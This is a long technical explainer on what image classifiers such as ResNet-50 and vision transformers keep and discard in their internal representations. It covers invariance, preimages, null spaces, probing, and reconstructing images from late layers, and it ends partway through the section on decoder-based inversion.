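# What image classifiers keep and ignore: information and invariance in their internal representations

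## What an image classifier does to an image, layer by layer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute their answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, applies simple arithmetic to it and passes a new list on to the next. The list a layer produces for an image is called the image's representation at that layer, and each number in it is called an activation. The first list is the picture itself, and the last holds one score per class. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how much of the picture someone could still recover from the late layers, which visibly different pictures end up with the same numbers, and whether the answer depends on the things a person would look at.

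### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is a convenient example because its parts are typical.

The classifier is a convolutional network whose first layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. The network slides each filter across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large number where a vertical edge separates a bright area on the left from a dark one on the right. Each filter produces a map of 112 by 112 numbers.

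After a convolution comes a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and drops the others, which halves the width and height of the maps. Sixteen blocks of further convolutions follow. Each block adds its result to its own input, which reaches the addition through a "shortcut" around the convolutions. As the maps shrink, their number grows:

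| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape of the representation | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| First group of blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average pooling (penultimate layer) | 2,048 | 2,048 |
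| Logits | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The representation grows more than fivefold at the start and falls below the size of the picture only in the fourth group. Average pooling then replaces each 7 by 7 map with its mean. The 2,048 means form the penultimate layer, and the last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of them, called logits, which are the scores for each class. (*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) instead calls the 1,000 scores the "penultimate layer".) Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one.

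Several of these steps can destroy detail. ReLU erases how far below zero a number was. Max pooling erases the smaller values and the exact position of the largest, and average pooling erases where on the 7 by 7 grid a feature appeared. But a detail that disappears from one map may survive in another, so the diagram doesn't show how much is lost in total.

A vision transformer computes the same kind of output differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix and adds numbers that mark the patch's position. The resulting list of numbers, called a token, represents the patch in the layers that follow. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each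 token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The base model carries 197 tokens of 768 numbers through all 12 layers, so its representation does not narrow until the classification layer, which computes the logits from the class token alone. A convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on, and the model has to learn from data which patches are next to each other.

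### Training, and the changes it is meant to ignore

Training sets the network's weights. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on ImageNet, using 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each picture, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. After each batch of 256 pictures, the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this for up to 600,000 batches. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it has no term for how much detail a middle layer keeps.

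Programmers encourage some invariance through data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random while leaving their labels alone. Kaiming He and colleagues resized each picture at random, cropped a 224 by 224 pixel piece from it or its mirror image, and shifted the colours. A network that fits such data has to give much the same answer for a dog facing left and a dog facing right.

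Augmentation covers changes that somebody thought of in advance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. They found one for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classified several of them as ostriches. For 64 such pictures, the average distortion was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Many of the altered pictures also misled other networks, including some trained on separate data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that most convolutional networks are vulnerable to such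 changes.

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its label, L for the loss, E for the average over pictures and S for the set of permitted perturbations δ. In the experiments, S allows each pixel value to change by at most a small fixed amount. The program approximates the inner maximum by changing the picture in several small steps that raise the loss, bringing it back within the permitted set after each step. It then updates the weights on the perturbed picture. The resulting model is called robust, though it may not be robust to changes outside S.

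### Invariance and equivariance

If mirroring a photograph of a dog leaves the logits unchanged, they are invariant to mirroring. In an early layer, the feature maps tend to be mirrored along with the photograph, and the maps for left-leaning and right-leaning edges swap. When a fixed rule predicts how the representation changes, the representation is equivariant. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines a representation φ as equivariant with a transformation g if a single map M exists such that φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x) for every image x. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing.

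Lenc and Vedaldi measured how AlexNet responds to mirrored and upside-down pictures. Its top choice was wrong on 43% of ordinary test pictures, 44% of mirrored ones and 75% of upside-down ones. In the fifth convolutional layer, 255 of 256 maps responded to a mirrored picture about as they did to the original, apart from the position of the response. Only 47 did so for an upside-down picture. The criterion was tolerant, and Lenc and Vedaldi say that exact invariance almost never occurs.

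Their most telling result came from upside-down pictures, for which they fitted a linear map that undid the flip inside the network. Applying the map after the first layer returned the error to 43%, and applying it after the fifth layer reduced the error to 51%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still present in the fifth layer, and the network scored poorly on them because the remaining layers could not handle how that information was arranged.

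### Why people expect only the class to survive

By the data-processing inequality, a layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so information lost at one layer cannot be recovered later. This applies only when "layer" includes everything the network passes on. In ResNet-50, the output of a block may hold more information than the output of the convolutions inside it, because the shortcut carries the block's input around them. In a vision transformer, the class token may gain information from one layer to the next because it draws on the patch tokens, but the full set of tokens cannot.

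The inequality permits information loss but does not require it. Many researchers expected heavy loss because naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, while the raw picture, at 8 bits per value, takes about 1.2 million. Differences in lighting, viewpoint and background also seem irrelevant to the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe it as a common hypothesis that representations collapse such differences. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) went further and wrote that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". They argue that because a training set is finite, any estimate of how a representation relates to the labels carries an error. Their bound on this error grows with the number of distinct states the representation can take, so a compressed representation has a better guarantee on new pictures. However, the guarantee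 describes the worst case, and a network with a poor guarantee may still do well.

Measurements give some support to the expectation that networks discard irrelevant detail layer by layer. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) reports that in trained networks, but not in untrained ones, the representation becomes less sensitive to smooth deformations of the image from layer to layer, and that this goes along with better accuracy. However, training also made the networks more sensitive to random noise, which doesn't fit well with a general removal of irrelevant detail. Lower sensitivity also doesn't establish that information is lost, because a difference between two images can shrink to a thousandth of its size and still be present in the representation.

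A network can classify images well while keeping all the detail in its input until the final step. The clearest example is *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018), a convolutional network whose layers can be run backwards. Each block splits its input into two halves, computes something from the second half and adds it to the first. Because the second half passes through unchanged, one can compute the same quantity again and subtract it to recover the first. Where other networks pool, this one moves neighbouring values into separate maps, which loses nothing. It can lose information only at the very end, when it averages the last maps and projects them onto the classes. On ImageNet it got 24.7% of pictures wrong, the same as the ResNet-50 in the paper's comparison, but it used 181 million weights against 26 million. A version with 29 million weights got 26.7% wrong, so discarding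 detail earlier may let a network do as well with fewer weights. Whether ordinary networks do discard it earlier has to be measured.

### Present, readable, used, relevant

Such measurements are easy to misread, because "the network keeps this information" can mean several things. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give separate formal definitions of three of them and treat agreement with human judgement as a further matter. Applied to the direction in which a photographed dog is facing, the four notions come out like this:

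| Notion | What it claims | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the direction | The layer and the set of pictures |
| Readable | A decoder of a stated kind can predict the direction from the representation, within a stated error | Also the kind of decoder and the error allowed |
| Used | Turning the dog round, with all else fixed, changes the output | The whole classifier |
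| Relevant | The direction matters to people for the task at hand | The people and the task |

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between present and readable information with an intercepted message in cipher. The message contains the enemy's plans in full, because unlimited computation could recover them, but a reader with ordinary means can learn almost nothing from it. Deciphering it makes the plans readable without adding information. Similarly, a classifier's layers make information about the class easier to read. By the data-processing inequality, the pixels already hold all the information about the class that any later layer holds, but picking out beagles with a simple weighted sum works on the penultimate layer and not on the pixels.

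To test whether a property can be read from a representation, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the frozen representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. A flexible probe may memorise its own training data, and probes do fairly well even on networks with random weights. A larger problem is that the probe and the network are trained separately, so a probe's success doesn't show whether the network's output depends on the property. Su and Zhang prove this with a toy case in which a representation consists of two unrelated numbers and the classifier uses only the sign of the second. A probe can read the first number perfectly, but changing that number never affects the classifier's output.

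Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same split between what probes can read and what the network uses in a real vision transformer, which they had trained to count black shapes in synthetic pictures. They probed single tokens for the count, then copied a token's activations from one picture's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from tokens lying on the shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens changed nothing. This is partly because the logits come from the class token alone, so the other tokens cannot affect the output after the last round of attention. In the middle layers, copying could change an answer of 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from the same tokens. The experiment covers one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures, which is enough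 to show that probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction, but too little to show how often they do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work that found a similar pattern in human vision, where an object's category was readable across much of the visual system but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

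Measurements inside a network can't show whether the information it uses is relevant to people, so that needs separate evidence. Information about the grass behind a dog may be present in a late layer, readable by a probe and used to compute the logits, but most people would still call the grass the wrong reason for the answer "dog". Su and Zhang found a similar problem in a benchmark of drone videos, where classifiers have to infer what a drone is about to do. The accuracy of the classifiers they trained was consistent with remembering particular flight programs and using static cues in the picture, and they found no sign that it depended on the drone's motion towards or away from the camera. They rate their evidence on this last point as weak, because they never changed the motion while holding everything else fixed.

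## When two different images are the same to a network

Two different images can produce the same activations at some layer of a network. The later layers then receive identical input, so they cannot distinguish the images. The preimage of a representation is the set of all inputs that produce it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define preimages at three points in a classifier. Write R(x) for the representation of picture x at a chosen layer, F(x) for its logits and D(x) for the predicted class, which is the class with the largest logit:

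- The layer preimage of x is every input x* with R(x*) = R(x).
- The logit preimage of x is every input x* with F(x*) = F(x).
- The class preimage of x is every input x* with D(x*) = D(x).

Each set contains the one before it. If two pictures match at a layer, the remaining layers compute the same logits for both, and so the same predicted class. The paper prints the last inclusion the wrong way round. Two pictures can have the same predicted class with different logits, such as (2, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 0).

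The set of images that get the same probabilities lies between the logit and class preimages. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give identical probabilities. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this property of the softmax in a proof.

A classifier with 1,000 classes is meant to sort every possible picture into one of 1,000 sets, so each set, called a class preimage, is always enormous. It is more surprising when very different pictures produce the same 1,000 logits or the same activations across a whole layer, and this is an error if people would give those pictures different labels.

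### Where exact equivalence comes from

A single unit with two inputs shows how a network can represent different images identically. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inputs (3, 1) and (5, 3) both give 2, because the subtraction cancels any amount added equally to x₁ and x₂. The preimage of 2 is therefore the whole line x₁ = x₂ + 2. The inputs (1, 3) and (0, 9) both give 0, because the ReLU turns every negative difference into zero. The preimage of 0 is the half-plane where x₁ is no larger than x₂. Adding a second unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), would distinguish (1, 3) from (0, 9), since it gives 2 for the first and 9 for the second. The two units together still could not distinguish (3, 1) from (5, 3), because both units depend only on the difference between x₁ and x₂.

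Wide layers can avoid both losses. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs to be one-to-one over all possible inputs. With one input, for example, ReLU(x) maps every negative value to zero, but a second output, ReLU(−x), preserves those values. Having 2n outputs is not always enough, because the weights also have to point in enough different directions. For layers with random Gaussian weights, they proved that as the layer grows, the probability that it is one-to-one approaches zero if it has up to 3.3 outputs per input, and one if it has at least 10.5.

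The first convolution of ResNet-50 has about 5.3 outputs per input. This meets the doubling condition but doesn't guarantee that different inputs give different outputs. Most of the later convolutions don't expand their input, although the shortcuts carry it around them. Whether a particular layer keeps all different inputs distinct depends on its weights, the constant that each unit adds and which inputs are allowed, as *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) explains. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking this is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

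*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) takes up the easier question of what a layer loses about one given picture. It treats each unit's output as a constraint on the layer's input. A positive output gives an equation, because the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. An output of zero gives only an inequality, because the value before the ReLU could have been zero or any negative number. If the active units give as many independent equations as there are input values, the preimage (the set of inputs that produce this output) is a single point. With fewer equations, some directions stay free, and the preimage is in practice a region, which is bounded if the inequalities close it off on all sides and unbounded otherwise.

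They tried this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They gave their network's first layer 3,500 units so that roughly 784 would be active for a typical digit. They assumed that digits activating at least 784 units had single-point preimages. Between 723 and 784 active units, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded, and below that range all were unbounded. The bounded preimages were so small that any change to the digit within them was imperceptible. The amount of information this layer loses therefore varies by digit, from none to a lot. In a different network with only 100 units in the first layer, they turned a "3" into a "6" and a "4" without changing any activation in that layer.

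Pooling merges inputs in a simpler way. Max pooling outputs 7 for a window containing 7, 1, 3 and 2, and also for one containing 7, 0, 0 and 0. Average pooling merges all maps with the same mean. At the end of ResNet-50 it replaces 100,352 numbers with 2,048, so the last feature maps can change in 98,304 independent directions without affecting the penultimate layer. Striding, or moving a filter several positions at a time, can skip values. A 1 by 1 filter that moves two positions at a time in each direction skips three quarters of its input. A 7 by 7 filter with the same stride uses all of its input, but produces a quarter as many values as it would if it moved one position at a time.

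Any layer much narrower than the picture must give some different pictures the same code, whatever its weights. A raw picture takes about 1.2 million bits, while the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 takes 65,536 at 32 bits per activation. There are far more possible pictures than possible codes, so many pictures must share a code. However, almost all possible pictures look like static, so this counting argument doesn't establish that any two photographs share one.

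The last layer, often called the head, can also give different representations the same output. It multiplies the 2,048 features f by a matrix W with 1,000 rows. The null space of W consists of the directions ν for which Wν = 0, so W(f + ν) = Wf. Because W has rank at most 1,000, its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. If only the probabilities matter, at least 1,049 dimensions can be ignored, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the base vision transformer, the class token has only 768 numbers, fewer than the 1,000 classes, so the head need not have a null space. The exact loss in that model comes from dropping the 196 patch tokens.

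A null direction in a late layer gives a pair of equivalent pictures only if some picture produces the altered features, and many lists of 2,048 feature values may not correspond to any picture. Behrmann and colleagues make the same point about stacked layers, where knowing what a later layer merges also requires knowing which values the earlier layers can produce.

### One-to-one on real data, many-to-one elsewhere

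Suppose that every real data point lies on the curve (t, t²) and that a network outputs only the first coordinate. A decoder that uses the curve's equation can recover every real input exactly by squaring the output to get the second coordinate. For example, it turns 0.5 into (0.5, 0.25). But every other point whose first coordinate is 0.5, such as (0.5, −3), also produces the output 0.5. The network is therefore one-to-one on the real data, even though it maps many possible inputs to the same output. If it output the second coordinate instead, the real points (0.5, 0.25) and (−0.5, 0.25) would both produce 0.25, and no decoder could determine which one was the input.

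Puthawala and colleagues note the same possibility for ReLU layers. Applying a ReLU to each input separately is not one-to-one in general, but it is if all the inputs are positive.

A decoder can therefore reconstruct every test photograph accurately from a network's representations, even if a search finds very different inputs that have exactly the same representation in that network. In the example, the code contains nothing about the second coordinate beyond what the first implies, and the decoder uses the curve to fill it in. Most methods of reconstructing photographs similarly depend on a natural image prior, an assumption about what ordinary images look like, to fill in what the representation leaves out.

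Off-curve inputs matter when someone creates them deliberately or when conditions change. If a new camera shifted every point to (t, t² + 1), the network's output would stay the same and the decoder would keep returning points from the old curve. How much this matters for a real classifier depends on the inputs it will receive, which cannot be determined from its weights alone.

### How close is close enough

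Researchers rarely find two visibly different images that produce exactly the same activations in a real network, so they usually accept a small distance between the representations and have to choose how small. Behrmann and colleagues call a network invariant to a change if its output stays exactly the same, and robust to the change if its output moves by no more than a chosen ε.

Unlike exact sameness, approximate sameness can hold between a first and second image and between the second and a third, but not between the first and third. With a tolerance of 1, for example, a representation at 0 matches one at 0.8, which matches one at 1.6, but 0 and 1.6 don't match. A chain of images, each matching the one before, can therefore end at an image whose representation is very different from the first one's.

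The raw distance also means little by itself. If we multiply all activations in a ReLU layer by 1,000 and divide the weights applied to them by 1,000, the network computes the same outputs, but every distance in that layer is 1,000 times larger. To interpret a distance, we need to compare it with a reference, such as the typical distance between two unrelated photographs.

Two changes that move a representation the same distance can affect the output differently, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A move of any length inside the null space of the head changes no logit, while a short move in another direction may change the predicted class. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, measured how often this happens in a vision transformer. They paired edits that kept a picture's content with edits that changed it, choosing pairs whose edits moved the representation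 by distances within 10% of each other. They compared the effects on the output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

In 11.1% of the matched pairs, the content-changing edit had at least twice the effect of the other edit. Among those pairs, the median ratio ranged from 2.43 to 3.59 depending on the layer, but these medians don't describe the typical matched pair. Distance is a usable but rough guide to the effect on the output, and it can mislead in individual cases.

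The singular values of a linear map are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks differences along a set of perpendicular directions. If a singular value is zero, the map is exactly invariant in that direction. If it is 0.001, multiplying by 1,000 would still recover the difference, but would also multiply any rounding error or noise by 1,000.

Behrmann and colleagues computed these singular values for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. A ReLU network is linear within a small region around each input, so the calculation is exact there. Over the first five layers of the wider network, the largest singular values grew and the small ones shrank considerably. In the sixth layer, where striding reduced the size of the representation, far fewer nonzero values remained. Inverting that layer would be more stable along the remaining directions,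 but more directions had been lost completely. i-RevNet makes the opposite trade-off. It merges no inputs before its final step, but it shrinks many differences so severely that running it backwards is very unstable.

### Testing a named change or searching for unnamed ones

One way to find a network's invariances is to pick a change, such as rotation, apply it to many pictures and measure the response. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, devised an early score of this kind. For each unit they set a threshold that its response exceeds on 1% of random inputs, and said that the unit "fires" above it. They then took the inputs to which the unit responded most strongly, transformed them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The score is

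S = (share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires) / (share of random inputs on which it fires)

A unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs scores 30, and the highest possible score is 100. The division prevents a unit from scoring high just because it fires all the time. A unit's response can fall a long way without affecting the score, as long as it stays above the threshold.

They used artificial stripe patterns and natural video. For the video, the transformed inputs were the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later, which covers only small changes at 60 frames a second. Most of their networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and none were classifiers. Single-layer autoencoders scored 25.88 without any constraint on the weights or activity and 32.41 at best. Adding layers raised the score only modestly, whereas convolutional networks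 with built-in pooling gained much more with depth.

Lenc and Vedaldi's measure of invariance in AlexNet depends on an explicit tolerance. For each change to the image, such as a quarter turn, they fitted a linear map to predict the feature maps' values after the change. They then ranked the feature maps by how well each one predicted itself after the change. Starting from the top of the ranking, they replaced the fitted predictions with the feature maps' own values for as long as classification got no more than 5% worse. They counted the feature maps in this group as invariant, so a stricter limit would have produced a smaller group.

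By this count, invariance doesn't simply increase from layer to layer. In the first layer, 42 of 96 feature maps were invariant to a quarter turn, compared with 27 of 256 in the second, 120 of 384 in the third and 56 of 256 in the fifth. The share invariant to shrinking the picture fell from 95 of 96 in the first layer to 69 of 256 in the second, then rose to 252 of 256 in the fifth.

Tests of named changes are easy to interpret, but they cover only the changes somebody thought to try. The alternative is to search the preimage directly, by altering a picture while holding its representation fixed. Researchers use such searches to make the model metamers they show to human observers. A search can reveal invariances nobody expected, but a single example doesn't show how common they are, and the search may produce images that don't resemble real pictures.

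Geometric methods search systematically around one picture for others that give the same output. They start from the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input value. A small change v to the picture changes the output by roughly Jv, so directions with Jv = 0 have no effect to first order. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) describes a way to extend these directions into long paths by stepping along one, recomputing the directions at the new point, and stepping again. The output stays constant along an ideal path, but a computer takes finite steps and only approximates it.

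The same work notes that a classifier's probabilities must sum to one, so they have one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. For ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes, at most 999 of the 150,528 independent directions around a given picture can change the probabilities to first order. Most of the other directions add odd specks and noise that people would not care about either. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to transformers for images and text.

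Networks also often respond very unevenly to the directions that do have an effect. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the singular values of the Jacobian for four image encoders. In three of them (CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) the values fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of the sensitivity and the encoder is approximately invariant to the rest. In Barlow Twins the values stay nearly level, so it lacks this approximate invariance.

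Tanvir and Zhong, who ran the matched-distance test, weigh directions by their effect on the predicted probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σ p(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ, where g(y) is the gradient of log p(y)

The sum runs over the classes y, and the gradient is with respect to the representation. For a small change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) applies the same quantity to pixels to split a medical image into a part along the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive and a part containing the rest.

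This measure depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the Fisher information for the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a given change in the logits counts about 250 times less at 0.999 than at 0.5. Low sensitivity to a direction may mean that the features do not change along it, or only that the softmax probabilities are close to 0 and 1.

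Tanvir and Zhong combine this geometry with named changes to images. For each of 1,000 photographs, they made 10 variants that keep the content and 64 that alter it. They then searched for directions in which the output is much more sensitive around the altered variants than around the content-preserving ones, and kept the best 16. They call these an "invariant subspace" because what lies in it should change only when the meaning does, which makes it nearly the opposite of a null space.

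To test the result, the researchers copied parts of one picture's representation into another's in the tenth layer of the vision transformer and measured how much the output changed. Copying the 16 directions from a content-preserving variant gave an average KL divergence of 0.002, and copying them from a content-changing variant gave 0.571. Copying everything except those directions from a content-changing variant gave 0.187. The 16 directions have a disproportionate effect on the output, but the other directions also account for a good deal of the effect of changed content. The outcome also depends on the researchers' judgement of which edits preserve the content.

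### What lies in the null space of the last layer

A null space is easy to compute, but its directions are lists of numbers, with no indication of what they mean in a picture. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to describe these directions in words. Their method, SING (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry), works on the features f that enter the head.

The method begins with a singular value decomposition of the head's weights, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space, and Σ holds the singular value for each. Directions with a nonzero singular value affect the logits, and the rest, which form the columns of a matrix Vₙ, span the null space. The null component of f is VₙVₙᵀf, and subtracting it gives features f̃ with the same logits. For example, if a head's only logit equals the first of two features, f = (3, 4) becomes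 f̃ = (3, 0), and the logit is 3 for both.

Yadid and colleagues then translate f and f̃ into the feature space of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, so that the angle between a picture and a phrase indicates how well they match. The translator T is a linear map fitted separately for each classifier. Two scores, both in degrees, compare the translated features:

- The attribute score is the angle between T(f) and a phrase minus the angle between T(f̃) and the same phrase. A positive score means that removing the null component brought the features closer to the phrase.
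- The image score is the angle between T(f) and T(f̃), which measures the overall change.

For the phrase "an image of a" followed by the correct class, the attribute score should ideally be close to zero and the image score high. The null space would then contain plenty of variation, such as in backgrounds and colours, but little that is relevant to the class. In one illustrated example, changes below about 3 degrees in the attribute score and 10 degrees in the image score were barely visible.

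They compared five networks on 10,000 feature lists each, drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained on pictures without labels, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt101 had the lowest. DinoViT's attribute scores for single classes were typically below 1 degree. ResNet-50's were larger and varied more across classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the most affected. The ranking of the five networks stayed the same when they replaced CLIP with another model, EVA02.

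They also moved features of sports cars through the null space, which leaves the logits unchanged, towards the phrase "an image of a jellyfish". They adjusted the step so that the image score was 40 degrees for every network. The size of the attribute score was 5.0 degrees for DinoViT, 9.19 for BiT-ResNet, 11.15 for ResNeXt101, 12.04 for ResNet-50 and 12.38 for EfficientNet.

Yadid and colleagues conclude that DinoViT is better at keeping class information out of its null space. But the null spaces differ greatly in size, and the paper doesn't report the sizes or describe a correction for them. In their code, DinoViT has 1,024 features, so with 1,000 classes its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions, or 2%. ResNet-50's has at least 1,048 out of 2,048, or 51%. Removing half of the directions will probably disturb the class more than removing 2% of them, whatever the network has learned.

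Equalising the image score in the jellyfish test controls how far the features move, but not how many directions they can move in, so differences in null space size can still affect the result. If the direction towards "jellyfish" were random with respect to the head, about 15% of its length would lie in a null space of 24 dimensions out of 1,024, against about 72% for 1,048 out of 2,048. DinoViT would then be harder to steer simply because its null space is smaller. A fairer comparison would remove equally large parts of each null space, or compare each null space with random sets of directions of the same size. Until somebody does this, the ranking is weak evidence about how the networks were trained.

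The translator adds some uncertainty. On held-out pictures, the average cosine similarity between the translated features and the true CLIP features was 0.8946, an angle of about 27 degrees. That angle is much larger than most of the attribute scores, although errors shared by f and f̃ may partly cancel. The translator also learned from the features of real pictures, which f̃ may not resemble. For example, ResNet-50's features are never negative because they are averages of ReLU outputs, but subtracting the null component can produce negative values. Yadid and colleagues generate pictures from the translated features, but only as illustrations.

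The curve example shows how class information in the null space can also be present in the logits. For a network that outputs the first coordinate, the second coordinate is the null component, and removing it turns (0.5, 0.25) into (0.5, 0). The new point is off the curve, but the output 0.5 still determines the original point. Similarly, the features that identify a porcupine may lie partly in ResNet-50's null space while the logits carry the same information in another form. SING shows what the head does not use directly, but finding out how much the logits reveal about real pictures requires trying to reconstruct the pictures from them.

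## Reconstructing an image from a late layer

Suppose that someone has the 1,000 logits a classifier computed for a photograph, along with the classifier itself, but has lost the photograph. Since 2014, researchers have developed three kinds of method for getting an image back from a late representation. They call every result a "reconstruction", but the methods produce different things:

- A matched image is any image to which the network gives nearly the same representation.
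- An average image is the mean of all the natural photographs that share the representation.
- A sampled image is one photograph-like image, drawn at random from those that could have produced the representation.

A representation may fit two photographs equally well, such as one of a dog on the left of a lawn and its mirror image. A search for an image that matches the representation could return either photograph, or a picture with two dogs or coloured static if these produce the same representation. The average of the two photographs shows two half-transparent dogs. A sampler produces an image of one solid dog, which is on the left about half the time.

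### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi find matched images by looking for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Φ(x) is the representation of x at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ is the representation of the lost photograph. R(x) is a penalty on images that don't look like ordinary photographs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise and lowers this total in small steps, just as training lowers the loss, but it changes the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed.

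The penalty R is this method's natural image prior. It is crude, with two parts that contain no information about what dogs or lawns look like. The first discourages pixel values far outside the normal range. The second, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. The usual version of total variation left isolated spikes in the results. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

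Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the search to every layer of AlexNet, using 100 photographs it had not been trained on. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The sixth and seventh layers have 4,096 units each, and the eighth outputs the 1,000 logits. The images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were faithful to the originals, though fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of parts similar to those in the original. For example, a flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes.

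At the last layer, the average error was only 8.5%. This error is the distance between the representation of the image found and the target Φ₀, divided by the average distance between the representations of two different test photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the match was no closer than an unrelated photograph. An error of 8.5% means that the search found an image with nearly the same logits as the original, but it doesn't measure whether the two images look alike.

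With the prior tuned for each layer, the last layer's error of 8.5% was the lowest in the network. The first convolution had an error of 10.0%, even though its reconstructions were close to copies of the photograph, because matching 1,000 logits is easier than matching the 290,400 numbers in the first convolution. Dividing the weight of the smoothness penalty by 100 lowered the last layer's error to 5.3%. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that when they weakened the prior considerably, the images still matched the logits very well but barely resembled natural images.

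The result also depends on the random noise from which the search starts, so Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times and compared the results. The comparison shows some of the ways images can differ while the network represents them almost identically. It doesn't show how common these differences are among real photographs, because the penalty biases which images the search finds.

### Averaging the photographs that share a representation

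Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, took a different approach and trained a second network, a decoder, to turn representations back into images. They passed the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, whose weights stayed fixed, and adjusted the decoder f to minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ))‖²

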